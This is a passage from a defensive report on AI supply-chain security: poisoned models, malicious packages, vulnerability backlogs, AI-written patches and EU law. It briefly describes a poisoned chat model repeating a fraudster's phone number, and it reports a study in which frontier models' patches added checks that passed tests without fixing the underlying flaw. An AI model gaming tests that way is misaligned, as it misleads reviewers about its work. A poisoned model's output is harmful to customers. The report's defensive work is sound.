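This needs no training, but it will probably work well only if the clean and bad base models are very similar, such as two releases of the same model. The company would have to test the result thoroughly, so the shortcut is more useful as a temporary fix than a permanent one.

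Text from the bad model may also remain in the assistant's document store, which contains past solutions. Staff may have saved some that the chat model drafted. If one includes the fraudster's number, a clean replacement model could retrieve it and repeat it to a customer. The company should search the store for the number and review what the bad model wrote while it was in use.

A company that has published its own derivatives should also warn the people who downloaded them, because deleting the model from the hub prevents new downloads but does not notify existing users.

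### Responding when the model is hosted

If the provider of the hosted model reports a problem, the company can ask for an earlier version, switch to another provider, or turn off the feature. The gateway makes switching easier, but prompts written for one model often work less well with another. If the problem may have exposed keys or customers' messages, the company also needs to change its keys and find out which messages were affected.

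The company should request a pinned version of the model wherever the provider offers one. This prevents unexpected changes but can delay a security repair, because the provider may apply the repair only to a newer version. Someone has to read the provider's notices and decide when to switch.

After any change, the company can repeat its fixed set of test questions. Suppose the model answered 92% of 200 questions correctly before the change and 85% afterwards. If the model's real accuracy had not changed and the two runs were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time. The company therefore has good reason to look at the wrong answers before moving customers to the new version.

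The contract has to cover what the company cannot test, so it should require notice of changes and security problems, a minimum period during which old versions remain available, and enough detail about an incident for the company to identify affected customers. A small company may not be able to negotiate these terms, but it can at least keep a second provider ready.

### The first 48 hours, with and without a graph

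Suppose an advisory warns on Tuesday morning that a malicious version of the gateway library was on PyPI for three hours on Monday. Like the malware in LiteLLM, it steals credentials whenever Python starts. The company's build pipeline installed that version in the support assistant and in the prompt-testing dashboard, whose developers hadn't added the gateway themselves but used an evaluation tool that depends on it.

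| Hours after the advisory | With a dependency graph | Without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A reverse search lists seven systems that include the gateway. Build logs show that two installed the malicious version. | A developer remembers that the assistant uses the gateway and finds the malicious version there. |
| 4 | The team disconnects the assistant, the dashboard and the build machine. Customers see a contact form. | The team disconnects the assistant. The dashboard's developers reply that they don't use the gateway. |
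| 12 | The team has replaced all three machines and starts changing every key they could read, including those used to publish releases. | The team has rebuilt the assistant. It puts new keys for the model providers in the company's shared key store. |
| 24 | The assistant is back, with the gateway pinned by hash. Staff check whether anyone used the old keys. | The assistant is back. The dashboard fetches the new keys from the store, and the malware steals them. |
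| 48 | Staff have checked all twelve systems for unauthorised releases and are working out what the chat window and console passed to the assistant. | A model provider reports strange activity on one of the new keys, and the team starts again. |

In the right-hand column, the team repaired the assistant correctly but still lost its keys because another system could read them. The team also overlooked the build machine, whose credentials could let an attacker publish a malicious version of any of the twelve systems.

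A search of every machine for the installed package would also have found the dashboard, and the company should run one even if it has a graph, in case the graph is missing an arrow. But with the graph, the company can get an answer within minutes and see which systems to disconnect first. The graph also covers systems that pass data to the infected ones, which a search for the package would miss.

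A graph helps more when the advisory concerns a base model, because a search for the base model's name or hash could miss the quantised chat model derived from it. Without a record of the chat model's lineage, the company could spend the 48 hours searching and wrongly conclude that it wasn't affected, while the assistant kept giving out the fraudster's number.

### How quickly maintainers fix what AI finds

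These procedures assume that someone has written a fix. AI now finds flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let outside organisations use its models to look for flaws under Project Glasswing, and it keeps a public ledger of flaws its models found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count of the ledger's entries on 2 November by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity.

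| Status | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Going by these labels, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure on its dashboard, with 629 flaws patched out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. This count includes fixes from maintainers who never replied to the report, so it is probably more accurate. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products.

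Many of the reports were also recent, so some maintainers had had only a few weeks to respond. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger gained 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November, but only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in how people judge rival sources, but even by Anthropic's figure, almost nine in ten reported flaws have no known fix.

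Some of the reported flaws may need no fix. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without this review. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and rejected 19. Six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. Each false report takes time the maintainer could have spent on a repair.

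Human review is also a bottleneck before the reports go out. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them.

The backlog matters to AI systems because they are built on ordinary software. The flaws Anthropic has disclosed include some in the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the web server nginx, which many inference servers depend on. A company may have to protect itself for months before a fix arrives, for example by turning off the affected feature or blocking outside access to it. At the CVE Program's July forum, Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation argued that organisations that depend on open-source software should contribute patches and expertise. A company that contributes a fix also benefits, because the fix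 reaches its own systems through normal updates.

### Fixes written by AI

AI can write some of the missing fixes. Chris Nims of Capital One told the forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. The forum's published notes don't give the number of fixes or their difficulty. A high rate would be unsurprising if most were routine upgrades, but more surprising if they involved rewriting complicated code.

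Ken Williams of Broadcom, however, said that AI can find a real flaw and still recommend a weak repair. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws, under varying instructions. Few of the repairs met the study's standard for success, which was to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added checks that passed the tests without correcting the underlying mistake.

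The two findings are compatible, because six deliberately difficult flaws are not typical of a company's backlog, and newer models may do better. But Mierczuk and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about the 80% figure. A reviewer who sees all the tests pass may approve an incomplete fix unchanged, and that fix would count among the 80%.

The company could let AI upgrade a dependency, run the tests and ask a developer to approve the change. When AI rewrites code that handles passwords or loads models, someone who knows that code should first write a test that reproduces the attack, then look for other ways to reach the same flaw.

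### The risk of fixing too quickly

A hurried fix can cause an outage. In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and several US government agencies within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that organisations are racing to patch flaws found by AI, and that this rush can itself cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes reports that banks gave a similar explanation.

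The government said it had no indication that the outages were linked. An official's explanation of one failure is also weak evidence of how often patches cause failures, since nobody reports on the thousands that work. Still, the mechanism is familiar, and former security officials interviewed in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gave the same warning about pressure to fix flaws quickly.

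The company can limit the damage from a faulty update by updating one inference server first and sending it a small share of customers' messages. If errors increase, it switches those customers back to the old version. It should also compare the model's answers before and after the update, because a new version of a machine-learning framework can change them without producing an error. Going back to the old version restores the flaw, so the company needs a temporary protection ready, such as blocking the vulnerable feature.

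### Waiting before installing new releases

Some companies don't install a package until it has been public for a set time, often several days. This protects them from malicious releases that others discover quickly. PyPI blocked LiteLLM's malicious releases in March and October on the day they appeared, so even a one-day delay would have kept them out.

The delay adds little risk when nobody is using the flaw yet. A company that waited a week before installing the repaired version of Transformers would still have had it 74 days before the flaw's CVE record appeared. But when attackers are already using a flaw, each day of waiting exposes the company to a known danger, and the problem that waiting is meant to avoid is only hypothetical.

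Waiting to install new releases also creates a free-rider problem. If every user had waited a week, the crash that exposed LiteLLM's malware in March might have come a week later, in which case the delay would have protected nobody. Security firms that scan new packages as they appear reduce this problem, though they won't catch everything.

Waiting about a week before installing routine updates is a sensible default, but urgent fixes should be exempt. For these, someone should confirm through the project's own advisory that the release is genuine, compare the package with its source code, and install it first on a machine without valuable credentials. These checks might take an hour or two. They would not catch an attacker who controlled both the source code and the project's announcements, so the company should still watch the new version closely.

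### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this work compulsory for manufacturers of "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Only the reporting duties in this table apply so far.

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report exploited flaws | Send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | 11 September 2026 |
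| Report severe security incidents | Meet the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines, and send a final report within a month of the 72-hour notification | 11 September 2026 |
| Keep an SBOM | List the product's components in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the top-level dependencies | 11 December 2027 |
| Handle vulnerabilities | Fix flaws without delay, provide free security updates in most cases, publish information about fixed flaws and offer a way to report new ones | 11 December 2027 |
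| Help suppliers of components | Report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains it, and share any fix that the manufacturer has written | 11 December 2027 |

Reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency through a shared platform. The reporting duties also cover products that were on sale before December 2027. Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They do not have to publish the SBOM, but authorities can ask for it.

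The SBOM requirement is too weak to help a company find every affected system. In the fleet of twelve, lists of top-level dependencies would show the gateway library in two systems but miss the five that include it through another package. A manufacturer that lists only top-level dependencies, the legal minimum, could struggle to find out within days whether its products contain an exploited flaw.

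The Act probably doesn't cover a support assistant that runs only on the company's website, because that is a service, not a product. It could cover an assistant built into the app for a connected dishwasher, along with the company's servers if the app needs them for one of its functions. It is less clear whether the Act covers models, because it defines software as computer code, and a file of weights might count as code or as data that the code uses.

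If weights do count, "without delay" will be hard to meet for a poisoned model, because retraining and testing a replacement may take weeks. The manufacturer could act sooner by switching off the feature or sending questions to a different model, but only if it has built the product to allow this.
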